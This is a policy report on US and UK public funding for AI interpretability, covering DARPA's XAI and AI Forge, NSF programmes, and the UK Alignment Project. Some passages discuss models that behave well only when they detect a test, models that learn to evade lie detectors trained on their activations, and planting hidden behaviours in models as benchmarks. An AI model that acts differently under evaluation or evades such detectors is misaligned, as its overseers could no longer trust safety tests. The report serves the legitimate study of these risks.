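Even with coaching, many participants held on to mistaken ideas. One player said an AI would "go for the biggest guy", when it actually attacked the nearest enemy. Some participants gave up on the AI after a few failures. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because they thought no human would fail that way.

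### An agent with nothing to explain

Before StarCraft, the same team had tried to explain the behaviour of an AI that played Amidar, an arcade game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The AI often turned into a side street just before an enemy reached it, which looked like strategy. The researchers wanted to be able to say, for example, that the AI had turned west to avoid the enemy and would otherwise have kept going.

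To check such a statement, the researchers removed the enemy and watched what the AI did. Its reactions followed no consistent pattern. They first blamed their explanation software, but then tested the AI with fewer enemies, with parts of the board already covered and from different starting points. The AI's score collapsed each time. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general strategy to explain.

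The team then compared training methods in several other games. In CoinRun, which generates many different levels, the method behind the Amidar player succeeded in 80% of new levels after training on 10,000, while a more robust method succeeded in 90%. The university and industry team also tried MuZero, a leading Google DeepMind system that plans ahead, but got it to work only in a very simple game. The other games required more computing than the team had, despite its contract worth nearly $8 million.

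### Whether the explanations were true

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the person who reads it, and faithful if it describes what the model actually did. Someone watching the Amidar player could have written a plausible but false explanation of its turn into the side street.

Critics of explainable AI say the field often rewards explanations for sounding plausible. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that most explanations, correct or not, make users more satisfied. Comparing a new method with no explanation, as many studies do, is therefore a weak test. A better experiment would include a group that gets false explanations.

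In its original call, DARPA suggested that teams might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning, or train a second network to write explanations without identifying the features that the first had used. Neither method guarantees that the explanation matches the system's computation.

Gunning and Aha had argued for a different standard in 2019, that an explanation must be judged by how much it helps people. Their measures cover much more than user satisfaction. A false explanation will usually mislead a user who has to predict the system's behaviour in new situations, or who loses points for trusting the system at the wrong time.

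This answer is reasonable for a tool that helps an operator do a familiar job, but it is inadequate for safety research, where researchers worry that a model may behave well in every test and differently afterwards. A false explanation can pass a prediction test if the test never covers the situation where the explanation predicts wrongly.

Druce and colleagues offer a stronger reply because they based their explanations on experiments that changed the AI's surroundings. In the StarCraft study, they also planted the faults themselves, so they knew what a correct explanation should contain. They acknowledge two remaining problems. Changing an image pixel by pixel can give misleading answers about concepts such as clothing. Many different changes can also alter a decision, and there is no settled rule for choosing which ones to show the user. For example, when flowers die because nobody waters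 them, people blame the gardener, although the flowers would also have survived if the Queen of England had watered them.

The wider field seems to have adopted user satisfaction, the easiest of DARPA's measures. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) calls the programme's guidelines "an important focal point" for research on explainable AI, and cites a review that found much of the literature still relies on questionnaires and interviews about user satisfaction.

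### What lasted

The programme produced a public collection of software, XAITK, and a large review of the psychology of explanation, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), with a bibliography of about 60 pages. DARPA required both, so their existence shows that the teams did the work they were paid for. The number of people who use them would be a better measure of their value.

David Bau, who leads NDIF, directly links the programme to current interpretability research. As a researcher at MIT, he worked on the Raytheon BBN project that matched neurons to concepts.

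DARPA's later work mostly went in other directions. DARPA described Assured Autonomy, which began in 2018, as an outgrowth of XAI, but it aimed to guarantee that learning systems behave safely, using mathematical proofs and monitoring. Through a more recent programme, CLARA, DARPA seeks systems that combine machine learning with automated reasoning and are easy to verify and explain. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* gives a maximum of $2 million per project. CLARA continues the idea of building interpretable models from the start, which is of little help in studying existing language models.

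It is less clear whether the armed forces adopted anything. A year after the programme ended, the Pentagon's test office posted a summary of it, DOT&E's *XAI* (2022). This shows interest, but not that the armed forces used any system from the programme.

### Lessons for a new programme

XAI is good evidence that DARPA can quickly bring together computer scientists, psychologists and companies to work on a neglected problem and get them to test their work on people. Few research grants would pay for studies with 12,700 participants. The programme is much weaker evidence that DARPA caused progress that would not have happened otherwise, because researchers were already developing explanation methods when DARPA published its call for proposals, and there is no comparison group of similar teams without DARPA money.

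The results also do not show whether contracts would work for studying the internals of language models, which is the aim of a programme that the White House proposed in 2025. The XAI teams' successes with small image classifiers may not carry over to models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and helping a user make better decisions is a different goal from finding out what a model computes.

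A new programme could borrow XAI's best experiments. The evaluator could plant hidden behaviours in several language models, give every team the same models, and score each team on how many behaviours it finds and how accurately it describes the mechanism behind each one. DARPA would need to write these common tests into the contracts from the start so that the plan doesn't loosen, as it seems to have done in XAI. It would also need to update the models every year or so, because a list of models fixed in 2016 would have left out the transformer.

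DARPA should include computing in its awards. Its call for proposals promised XAI teams test data and evaluation infrastructure, but the team that wanted to study MuZero still ran out of computing. For research on language models, DARPA could reserve time on a shared service such as NDIF.

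## The 2025 US AI Action Plan and proposals for a federal interpretability programme

In July 2025, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, a long list of recommendations for federal agencies. One recommendation was for DARPA to lead a new programme on interpretability and two related subjects. DARPA and NSF announced that programme, AI Forge, in June 2026. AI Forge is the closest thing the United States has to a federal interpretability programme, though much of it concerns other ways of making AI reliable.

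### What the White House recommended

The case for the programme takes up one paragraph of the plan, the text of which is in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), part of an online archive of AI policy. Developers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, so they have trouble predicting what it will do. The White House argued that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It made three recommendations:

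- DARPA should lead a "technology development program", with US CAISI and NSF, to advance interpretability, AI control systems and adversarial robustness.
- The next National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which guides federal research spending, should prioritise "fundamental advancements" in interpretability, control and robustness.
- The Pentagon, the Energy Department, US CAISI, the Department of Homeland Security, NSF and universities should organise a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control and security flaws.

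AI control means keeping a system within the limits its operators set, even if it tries to do something else. Adversarial robustness means a system keeps working properly under attack. Researchers can work on either without examining a model's internals, for example by building a sandbox that limits which files an AI agent can open. An agency could therefore follow the first recommendation and spend very little on interpretability.

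The plan provided no funding. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* notes that the plan is not an executive order and only recommends actions. Its passage on interpretability has no budget or deadline.

A research priority usually takes years to receive funding. The White House first includes it in the strategic plan, and its budget office then tells agencies to follow that plan. The agencies write their budget requests accordingly, and Congress decides what to fund. In January 2026, this process had barely begun. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing that month, mentions only one step, NSF's April 2025 request for public comments on the new strategic plan. The committee listed NAIRR's operations centre and OMAI as responses to other recommendations, but nothing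 for interpretability.

### How AI Forge works

DARPA was already preparing its programme. That same month, it brought together eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies to agree on research problems. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists the resulting 15 "critical challenges", five each for interpretability, control and robustness. DARPA plans to update the list every six months.

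On 1 June 2026, DARPA issued a *Request for Information* (2026) asking universities what they could contribute. Each university could submit one response and was asked to rank the three subjects by interest. A LessWrong post, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, drew AI safety researchers' attention to the request. DARPA received nearly 130 responses, according to its *AI Forge* programme page. It has not published the rankings, which would show how many universities put interpretability first.

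The request offered no money. The first call for proposals came from Riverside Research, the non-profit that administers the programme. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page by the company that runs the programme's website, sets out the process:

1. Each university submits one abstract of up to five pages on one challenge.
2. A governing council invites some of the teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day" and chooses the winners.
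3. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.
4. The team works for 12 months and then demonstrates its results to the council.

In the first round, a project could cost up to $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads but not computing. Teams separately listed the cloud computing or model credits they needed. They are expected to release their results under permissive open-source licences.

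That round has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. In late August 2026, the website listed 129 participating universities and no active projects. It has since added a research agenda for a second round, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, and a schedule is promised for 23 October.

### What a one-year project can do

The $1.5 million cap is generous for one year. DARPA's XAI teams received about the same amount per year on average, but they could plan for four years, while an AI Forge team has only one.

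A year is long enough to try an existing method on a much larger model or to turn a research prototype into usable software, but it is short for developing a new method, especially if the team has to hire people first. Doctoral students usually need funding for about five years, and few professors would recruit one with only a 12-month subcontract. AI Forge will therefore mostly help groups that already have staff and a promising method.

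The limit of one abstract per university is a bigger problem for interpretability. Northeastern, where NDIF is based, has to choose between its interpretability researchers and those who work on control or robustness. A university gets only one entry, however many excellent groups it has. Researchers can join another university's team, which helps a little. The rule does spread opportunities widely, and the August list includes many universities that rarely appear in accounts of AI research.

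Project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign researchers can take part but need government approval before the pitch stage. These rules could exclude or delay many people in a field that relies heavily on students from abroad.

AI Forge could provide access to closed models, which NDIF cannot. DARPA promises university researchers "frontier-scale compute and models" and wants AI companies to take part. However, the first-round guidance requires teams to estimate "model credits", which suggests paid use of a company's ordinary service. If so, interpretability teams would still have to work on open-weight models.

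### How much of AI Forge is interpretability

NSF describes the interpretability part of AI Forge as making "the behavior, decisions and impacts" of AI systems understandable to people. This goal is much broader than studying how a model computes its outputs, and only some of the five original challenges require access to a model's internals.

| Challenge | What DARPA wants to know | Needs the model's internals? |
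|---|---|---|
| Causal interpretability | Which internal mechanisms cause a decision, and how they behave under stress | Yes |
| Long-horizon failures | What caused a failure that appeared only after many steps | No; methods must work without them |
| Automated interpretability | How software can write explanations and check that they are true | Not necessarily |
| Agentic AI | Why an AI agent took a particular series of actions | Partly |
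| Scientific discovery | Whether an AI system's scientific results are correct | No |

The first challenge describes the field's needs well. DARPA says that many current methods show only that a feature "mattered", and asks for causal claims that researchers can test and operators can use to predict what a model will do. The third challenge addresses the main criticism of explainable AI, that a fluent explanation can be false. DARPA wants continuous checks so that automated explanations don't mislead the people who rely on them.

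Some research on model internals is classed as control rather than interpretability, so counting only the interpretability challenges would miss it. For example, DARPA suggests activation steering, in which an operator changes a model's activations while it runs, as one way to correct an agent that has gone off course.

Two of the second agenda's nine challenges are on interpretability: predicting failures as they emerge, and establishing what caused a failure and how to correct it. The challenge on scientific results has moved to a new subject, AI assurance. This grouping is more sensible, but interpretability's share of the challenges has fallen from 33% to 22%.

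DARPA expects to make "several" awards a year. Six awards at the first-round maximum would cost $9 million. If two-ninths of that went to interpretability, the field would get $2 million a year, slightly less than NSF's average annual spending on NDIF. DARPA could make more awards, or larger ones, since its original range went up to $3 million or higher. Even so, AI Forge's funding alone is unlikely to transform the field.

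DARPA justifies the programme by arguing that companies neglect research with no immediate commercial payoff. The argument is weaker for research on the internals of language models, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all published, than for challenges such as working out how an officer should audit a drone's planning software, which few companies will take on. Public money will add most by funding work that companies wouldn't do or wouldn't publish, such as independent checks of the companies' methods.

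### A programme on reliability

DARPA's CLARA programme, which combines machine learning with automated reasoning, shows that research on reliable AI can be very different from interpretability research. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) uses "assurance" to mean that people can verify a system and understand its explanations, which are based on logical proofs and approved building blocks of logic. Military & Aerospace Electronics gives medical decisions and supply chains as possible applications of CLARA.

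CLARA teams build new systems instead of studying existing models, and need different evidence. One applicant asked whether teams should plan for ethics review to test how well people understand the explanations, and DARPA replied that teams building the systems should not need to plan for it. The proofs can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but somebody would still have to test whether a doctor understands them. Counting CLARA as interpretability funding would make federal support look larger than it is.

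### Research budgets for 2027

AI Forge started while the White House was trying to cut most federal research. The president's 2027 request would cut NSF's budget by more than half but largely spare its AI research. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, lists $655.2 million of the remaining budget for AI research. That is at least 6% less than NSF says it currently invests in AI.

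The wider cut would still affect interpretability researchers. NSF estimates that the share of proposals it funds would drop from 18% to 7%. A professor would have to write 14 proposals to expect one grant, up from five or six. AI proposals might do better than average, but many researchers in other fields would have a reason to relabel their work as AI.

Congress has rejected such cuts before. Zhang (2025), in *Trump Plan Highlights AI for Science*, reported that the president asked to cut many of NSF's research directorates by 40% to 75% for 2026. Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion, only 3% less than the year before. But researchers may have to wait for money that Congress has approved. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that lawmakers at the July hearing asked about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants. Michael Kratsios,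 the president's science adviser, said he wasn't aware of the details.

At the same hearing, Kratsios said overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 but the government would spend $5 billion on AI for science. That sum is more than the president's entire budget request for NSF. The money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, so at least some of it might otherwise have gone to other research.

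Very little of it is likely to reach interpretability. The Genesis Mission, which applies AI to other sciences, supported 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The two overlap somewhat, because examining a model trained on protein data might teach a researcher something about proteins. DARPA mentions this as a second use for causal interpretability. A Genesis team could reasonably spend part of its budget on such work, but it would be studying specialised scientific models, and the findings might not apply to the language models that worry safety researchers.

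US CAISI is one of the few bodies whose budget would grow under the request, by $16 million, to a total of $27 million. About $11 million of the increase would pay for testing AI systems for their capabilities, weaknesses and security threats. The other $5 million would pay for publishing evaluations of frontier models and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". Neither item mentions interpretability. US CAISI could use interpretability methods in its tests, and it advises on AI Forge, but the larger testing budget would mainly support studying how AI systems behave.

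Its parent agency, NIST, faces a 53.8% cut. Comparing this with NSF's similar cut is misleading, because about two-thirds of NIST's reduction comes from removing one-time projects that Congress had added for 2026. Most of the rest comes from ending a programme that helps small manufacturers.

DARPA, AI Forge's main sponsor, is funded from the defence budget, so these cuts wouldn't directly affect it. They would matter more once an AI Forge project ends. A team with a good result after its 12 months would normally apply to NSF for a longer grant, and NSF might be rejecting 93% of proposals.

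### The Federation's proposal

*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, from the policy organisation the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a broader federal effort. A fellow in the organisation's AI safety programme wrote it while the government was still preparing the new strategic plan.

The memo mainly argues that powerful AI could arrive before researchers can reliably understand it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in 2025 that reliably understanding models could take five to ten years, while some forecasters expected AI with general human-level abilities as early as 2027. If the forecasters are right, the government will have to choose between using powerful systems that nobody understands and falling behind countries that do use them. Faster progress on interpretability would make that choice easier.

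This argument holds even if the dates are wrong, as long as understanding lags behind capability. It also assumes that public money would speed up interpretability research by a useful amount, and the memo offers little evidence for that. The shortage of hardware and engineers at universities suggests that money would help, but funding cannot guarantee that researchers will find methods that work on the largest models. The memo acknowledges that interpretability has sceptics.

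The memo recommends funding research, signing research agreements with companies and interpretability organisations, and favouring interpretable AI in government purchasing. It names agencies but does not estimate costs or cite legal authority. The table outlines how each recommendation could work under existing law.

| Recommendation | Who could act | Authority | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund research | NSF and DARPA | Existing powers to award grants and contracts; tax credits would need a new law | About $18 million a year for a programme the size of XAI |
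| Sign research agreements | US CAISI, Energy Department laboratories and DARPA | The Stevenson-Wydler Act for federal laboratories; "other transactions" for DARPA | Mainly staff and secure computing |
| Favour interpretable AI in purchasing | The White House budget office and purchasing agencies | An executive order or new procurement guidance | Higher prices or less capable systems |

The Federation wants the strategic plan to name interpretability as a "strategic priority" and wants Congress to fund it. An $18 million programme would take less than 3% of the AI research budget requested for NSF, so it would be affordable even when budgets are tight. The memo also suggests prizes, tax credits and advance market commitments, in which the government promises to buy a product if someone develops it.

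Grants are the safest of these because reviewers can judge a proposal without knowing exactly what success would look like. A prize or a purchase commitment needs a precise target. If the government promised to buy a tool that "explains" a model's decisions, a company could deliver one whose explanations were convincing but false. Frontier companies already do interpretability research, so much of a tax credit would pay them for work they had planned anyway.

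Under the second recommendation, government experts would attack an AI system to find security flaws, and interpretability researchers would help explain and fix them. The government knows more than companies about some threats, and companies have the models. A federal laboratory can share staff, equipment and facilities under a cooperative research agreement without paying the company, so the cost to taxpayers can be low.

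US CAISI already has voluntary testing agreements with several developers and could add interpretability to them. It would need staff who can do this work. The 34 new NIST positions in the 2027 request would help if some went to interpretability researchers. NSF is a less natural partner than the memo implies, because it funds other people's research and has no laboratories of its own.

A voluntary agreement lets the company decide what to share, so it could offer access to an older model or stop cooperating after an embarrassing result. A fix for a military system might also be kept secret, which would prevent other researchers from building on it. The memo is also optimistic that interpretability will improve model editing, which changes particular facts a model has learned, and unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge. It acknowledges that both can currently damage a model's other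 abilities.

The Federation's last proposal is that agencies count a lack of understanding of a system as a cost when they compare bids. For example, an agency that valued the risk of opacity at $2 million would choose a more interpretable system priced at $11 million over an opaque one priced at $10 million.

The $2 million figure is hard to choose. According to the memo, there is no accepted ranking of how interpretable different systems are, and developing standard measures may be premature. An agency that made up its own measure might favour whichever company produced the best-looking charts. It might also buy a weaker system that makes more mistakes, which would be a bad choice in medicine or defence.

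The federal government has recently used purchasing rules in this way. On the day the Action Plan came out, the president ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers can comply with the neutrality standard by releasing information about their models, such as evaluation results. An interpretability rule could likewise start by requiring bidders to describe how they examined a model's internals and what they found. This would cost little, and agencies could collect several years of answers before deciding whether to give any bidders preference based on them.

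### Rival proposals

Other proposals from the same period are more modest. According to the Federation's memo, Amodei suggested in 2025 that companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. Requiring this would take a law or a purchasing rule, but very little government money. Disclosure would mainly reveal what companies already do, and it wouldn't help a university group that has no access to a large model.

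Bau and colleagues proposed in 2025 that NIST set up a working group on standards for interpretability and control. This would address the measurement problem that undermines the Federation's purchasing plan. It would also be cheap, requiring little more than meetings and a few staff. But the group might settle on standards too early. If NIST had written them in 2019, they might have rewarded the heatmaps then popular for explaining image classifiers.

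The Institute for Progress, a think tank, favoured fast, flexible grants and contracts built around a specific challenge. AI Forge has adopted much of this approach, with short abstracts, quick decisions and one-year projects. In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI, a panel set up by Congress, recommended more federal research on interpretability. The 2019 version of the strategic plan covered similar topics. Inclusion in the plan has not led to a dedicated programme in the years since, which is a reason to doubt that the Federation's first step would achieve much without funding.

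Some critics think the government should not favour the field at all. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that years of work on the mechanisms inside models had revealed little about how the models behave. The Federation replies that interpretability should be one part of a safety strategy that also includes evaluations and control. This answer is reasonable and fits the Action Plan's grouping of interpretability with control and robustness, but it doesn't settle how to divide the money among them.

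A useful first step would be to fund a common test on language models with planted behaviours, which would provide the measurements all these plans need. NSF could use the results to help choose grants, NIST could base standards on them, and purchasing agencies could use them to judge whether a company's claims are meaningful. DARPA calls for rigorous benchmarks in its agenda, but the AI Forge process ends with each team demonstrating its results to the governing council. A shared test would make those demonstrations much easier to compare.

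### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF has run a targeted AI safety programme before. In 2023 it opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million grant programme that it funded with the philanthropic organisations Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and it announced the first $10.9 million of awards later that year.

The programme covered safety in general. NSF wanted researchers to show that a whole system, such as a robot with a learned controller, would behave safely even in conditions its designers had not expected. Interpretability was one accepted approach, because examining a model's internal logic can reveal problems that testing from outside would miss. The $20 million shouldn't be counted as interpretability funding, but it shows NSF can include the subject in a call without creating a separate programme.

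It also shows how donors and NSF can help each other. Donors get NSF's reviewers and its connections to universities, and NSF gets money for a subject that might otherwise lose out to older fields. But donors influence which subjects get attention, and a programme that depends on them may end when their interests change. NSF can limit that influence by choosing the winners itself.

The case for shared funding would be stronger under the 2027 request. In 2021, NSF's director told Congress that the agency could fund only half of the proposals that deserved support. If the success rate fell to 7%, NSF would reject many more good projects that its reviewers had already assessed. A donor could fund the best rejected proposals on interpretability. At $1 million each, $20 million would cover 20 of them. This would be quicker than designing a new programme, and the number of good rejected proposals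 would be a measure of unmet demand.

### Whether X-Labs could house a programme

NSF's X-Labs initiative, which started in May 2026, is much larger. NSF plans to invest $1.5 billion over about a decade, or about $150 million a year. It pays independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs as they reach agreed milestones. Granted AI, a company that tracks funding opportunities, compares the awards to DARPA's.

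This arrangement would suit interpretability well, because an independent team could hire engineers more easily than a university can on ordinary grants. It could also spend several years building tools and running them on the largest open-weight models, which an AI Forge project couldn't do in 12 months. A tenth of the X-Labs budget would be $15 million a year, more than six times NSF's average spending on NDIF.

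Milestones would need to be measurable. A target such as "explain 80% of a model's behaviour" would be meaningless, because nobody knows how to measure it. NSF could instead ask a team to find planted behaviours, first in a small model and then in much larger ones. It could also fund resources for other researchers, such as a model service that stays available and runs a set number of outside experiments.

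However, interpretability is not on the current list. In September 2026, NSF announced three more topics: AI for physical systems, the link between genetic sequences and their function, and the physical limits of computing. An earlier topic was quantum systems. NSF says the September topics complete its list for 2026, so an interpretability topic could not come before 2027.

NSF would also have to find the money. If Congress funded NSF at the level the president requested, X-Labs' average annual cost would be almost 4% of the agency's budget, and every new topic would compete with ordinary grants that the agency was already cutting. If Congress keeps NSF's budget near its present level, an interpretability lab is a realistic option. Otherwise, NSF would do better to expand NDIF, which already has a team, working software and users.

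## The United Kingdom: the Alignment Project and the AI Research Resource

The British government supports research on AI models mainly through the Alignment Project and the AI Research Resource (AIRR). The Alignment Project gives grants and cloud computing credits to researchers around the world who study how to make AI systems do what people intend. AIRR gives researchers in the UK time on public supercomputers, but no money. Interpretability research can qualify for both, though neither is mainly for it.

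The UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), runs the Alignment Project, a fund it opened on 30 July 2025. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the White House had called for similar funding in its AI Action Plan a week earlier. The institute announced the first awards in February 2026, more than three months before DARPA asked universities what they could contribute to AI Forge.

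### The size of the fund

The fund started with just over £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution. Sixty projects share the money, an average of £450,000 each. Grants normally range from £50,000 to £1 million.

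Most of the partners are from outside the British government. Four technology companies contribute: OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Philanthropic and investment groups such as Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures also contribute, as do public bodies in Canada and Australia. Two British research funders, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, are also partners.

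An average grant from the £27 million fund would employ a few researchers for a year or two. The fund is almost twice the size of the $20 million programme on safe learning systems that NSF ran with private donors, though it is "a rounding error", as the technology news site DIGIT put it, beside the trillions going into AI development.

A bigger weakness is that researchers can't count on the fund continuing. In its February 2026 press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the government promised a second round that summer. By August, applications were closed and the AI Security Institute wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely" to run a similar programme in 2026, though it still expected to offer other academic grants. One round doesn't give a professor the steady funding needed to build an interpretability group.

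### How the institute chose the projects

The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and its later answers to applicants describe the process:

1. Applicants described the problem in up to 500 words, their planned results in another 500 and their budget in 200.
2. The institute's "research sponsors" judged these outlines on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. A proposal had to pass on all five.
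3. Each shortlisted team worked with a sponsor for about four weeks to write a full proposal.
4. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions.

More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in eight countries. About one applicant in 13 succeeded. Around seven in eight were rejected at the outline stage, and 59% of the shortlisted teams were funded.

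The institute's own researchers therefore had more influence over the outcome than the independent panel, which saw only the proposals they had let through. The published timetable also allowed them only one week between the deadline for outlines and the results. Specialists can probably recognise a hopeless proposal in a few minutes, but a week is very little time to weigh several hundred plausible ones, especially from fields they don't know well.

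Some of the rules suit interpretability better than AI Forge's. A university can submit any number of distinct applications, and project leaders can have any nationality. Most projects last six months to two years, with one year as the default, according to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*.

Hiring is still difficult. The institute wanted teams to start within about two weeks of signing an agreement, although applicants could build recruitment time into their plans. Grants can pay doctoral students for their work on a project, but they can't fund a whole four-year doctorate. The institute also pays monthly in arrears, which is manageable for a university but could be hard for a small non-profit that has to cover salaries first.

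### What the fund asked interpretability researchers to study

Interpretability was one of the fund's research areas, and the institute's researchers described four problems within it for applicants.

They wanted better lie detectors that read a model's activations. A probe may seem to detect what a model believes when it detects what the model thinks the user believes. A detector may also stop working if developers train a model against it, because the model can learn to lie in ways the detector misses. Researchers would like to know whether there is an internal mechanism that a model can't avoid using when it deceives people, because a detector aimed at it would be much harder to evade.

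The institute also asked for methods that will work on future models. Researchers usually work out what a feature means by looking at the words that activate it, which would be much less informative for a model that reasons at length in its activations without writing any words. The institute suggested testing current methods on systems that already outperform people in a narrow field, such as chess programs, because some of their concepts may be unfamiliar to people. It also asked for cheaper ways to train sparse autoencoders.

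Another problem was how to change a model's internal state reliably. If researchers could alter how a model represents its situation, they could check for behaviour that is hard to provoke with prompts. The last problem was how to use a model's internals to find situations in which it would misbehave, so that developers could include those situations in its training.

These are good topics for a public funder because they all concern whether safety tests can be trusted. A lie detector that works on an 8-billion-parameter model may fail on a much larger one, and the institute asked whether such methods carry over from weaker models to stronger ones.

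### The ELLIS project on test awareness

One award that clearly includes interpretability went to Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, in Germany. They are studying test awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass safety evaluations and still be dangerous in use.

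The ELLIS Institute (2026) says the grant will pay five researchers to work full time for two years, but doesn't give the amount. The fund's usual maximum of £1 million would come to £100,000 per researcher per year, so the award is probably towards the top of the range. The team plans to publish benchmarks, methods for probing models, recipes for training models that show the problem, and code for steering activations.

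A researcher could use these products together, first training a probe on activations from obvious tests and ordinary conversations to find a pattern that distinguishes them. The researcher would then run a safety test twice, once normally and once with that pattern suppressed. If the model behaves worse the second time, its original score may have depended on recognising the test.

Suppressing any pattern can damage a model, so worse behaviour alone would prove little. A careful study would also change the activations by the same amount in random directions. If those changes had no similar effect, the case for test awareness would be much stronger. Models deliberately trained to behave differently under test would provide another check.

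The ELLIS Institute announced the two-year project in February 2026, so it is early to expect results. The project also shows why it is hard to judge whether a grant leads to work that would not have happened otherwise. Abdelnabi had already published research on changing a model's awareness of tests, and the institute's researchers cited it when they described the fund's priorities. The grant probably allowed a larger and faster project, but the group might have continued on the subject without it.

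### Interpretability's share of the awards

The institute has published a list of all the awardees, so interpretability's share could be counted in full. Descriptions of eight projects give a rough idea of that share. One is the ELLIS project, and the institute chose three others to illustrate the range of its awards. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes the remaining four, all in Canada and none mainly about interpretability.

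The three that the institute highlighted are about different subjects, although two have some connection to interpretability:

- LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce.
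- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems.

LawZero's approach could make a system easier to supervise, but readable messages between components don't show how each component computed its message. The Stanford project is about how training shapes a model, and researchers would still have to examine the model's internals to learn how it works.

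If one project in eight studied interpretability, the 60 awards would include seven or eight such projects, worth about £3.4 million at the average grant. This is a rough guess, because the eight projects are a small, non-random sample. The fund's breadth does suggest that interpretability accounts for a minority of its projects. The examples of supported subjects in OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* include complexity theory, economics, cognitive science and cryptography, but not interpretability.

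That may be a sensible choice, because several frontier companies already do interpretability research, while few employ many economists or cryptographers to work on alignment. Funding neglected subjects may bring in more new ideas. The drawback is that fewer outsiders can check the companies' interpretability findings.

### What the institute can do that a university can't

The institute also does its own research. It has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it offers them "priority access to top models". Its alignment researchers advise the teams it funds.

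How much interpretability research the institute could do depends largely on what "access" means. Early access to a finished model through a text interface would let it test the model's behaviour before public release, but not run interventions. With access to activations, it could check whether a lie detector developed on an open-weight model also works on a leading closed one. With the parameters, it could run almost any interpretability experiment if it had enough computing power.

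University researchers normally have none of these options for closed models. OpenAI acknowledges that alignment work requiring frontier models and large amounts of computing is "often difficult for independent researchers to explore". In its view, outsiders are most useful for conceptual and theoretical work that doesn't depend on any one company's plans.

This is partly true, since proving a theorem doesn't require a supercomputer. But the difficulty also comes partly from decisions by OpenAI and its competitors. If these companies gave vetted outside researchers structured access to their closed models, the researchers would be well placed to examine them, because they have no commercial interest in favorable results.

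The institute could link the two groups. Under the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), researchers own what they develop, but the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence to use it. The ELLIS team could therefore build a probe for test awareness on open models, and the institute could try it on a closed model if the developer allowed access to activations. In *Grants*, the institute already presents something similar as a benefit of its Challenge Fund, a separate programme of grants of up to £200,000, telling applicants that their research "could be applied to real world model testing".

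Public money would achieve more this way than by funding another paper on an open-weight model. But the work would depend on companies' cooperation, and a company could refuse to let the institute publish an unfavourable result. Outsiders would learn most if the institute and the company agreed on publication terms before the experiment.

### The AI Research Resource

AIRR's two original machines are Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, with 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 chips, and Dawn at the University of Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel GPUs. The OECD puts the government's commitment to them at more than £350 million by 2030, about 13 times the size of the Alignment Project.

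Isambard-AI alone has over one and a half times as many GPUs as all the federally supported machines on the NAIRR list combined. If it ran around the clock, it would provide about 48 million GPU-hours a year. Dawn is less convenient for most interpretability groups because it uses Intel chips, and researchers generally write AI code for NVIDIA's and may have to adapt it.

If both machines ran continuously for five years, £350 million would come to roughly £1.20 per GPU-hour. The real cost is likely to be higher, because no supercomputer is busy all the time. The estimate also treats Intel and NVIDIA GPU-hours as equivalent, which they aren't. It is still useful for comparing grants of computing time with grants of money.

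AIRR is part of a £1 billion government plan to expand the country's computing capacity twenty-fold over five years, according to *AIRR compute opportunity*. By mid-2026, UKRI was offering small businesses time on Isambard-AI and another machine, Zenith.

### Access to AIRR

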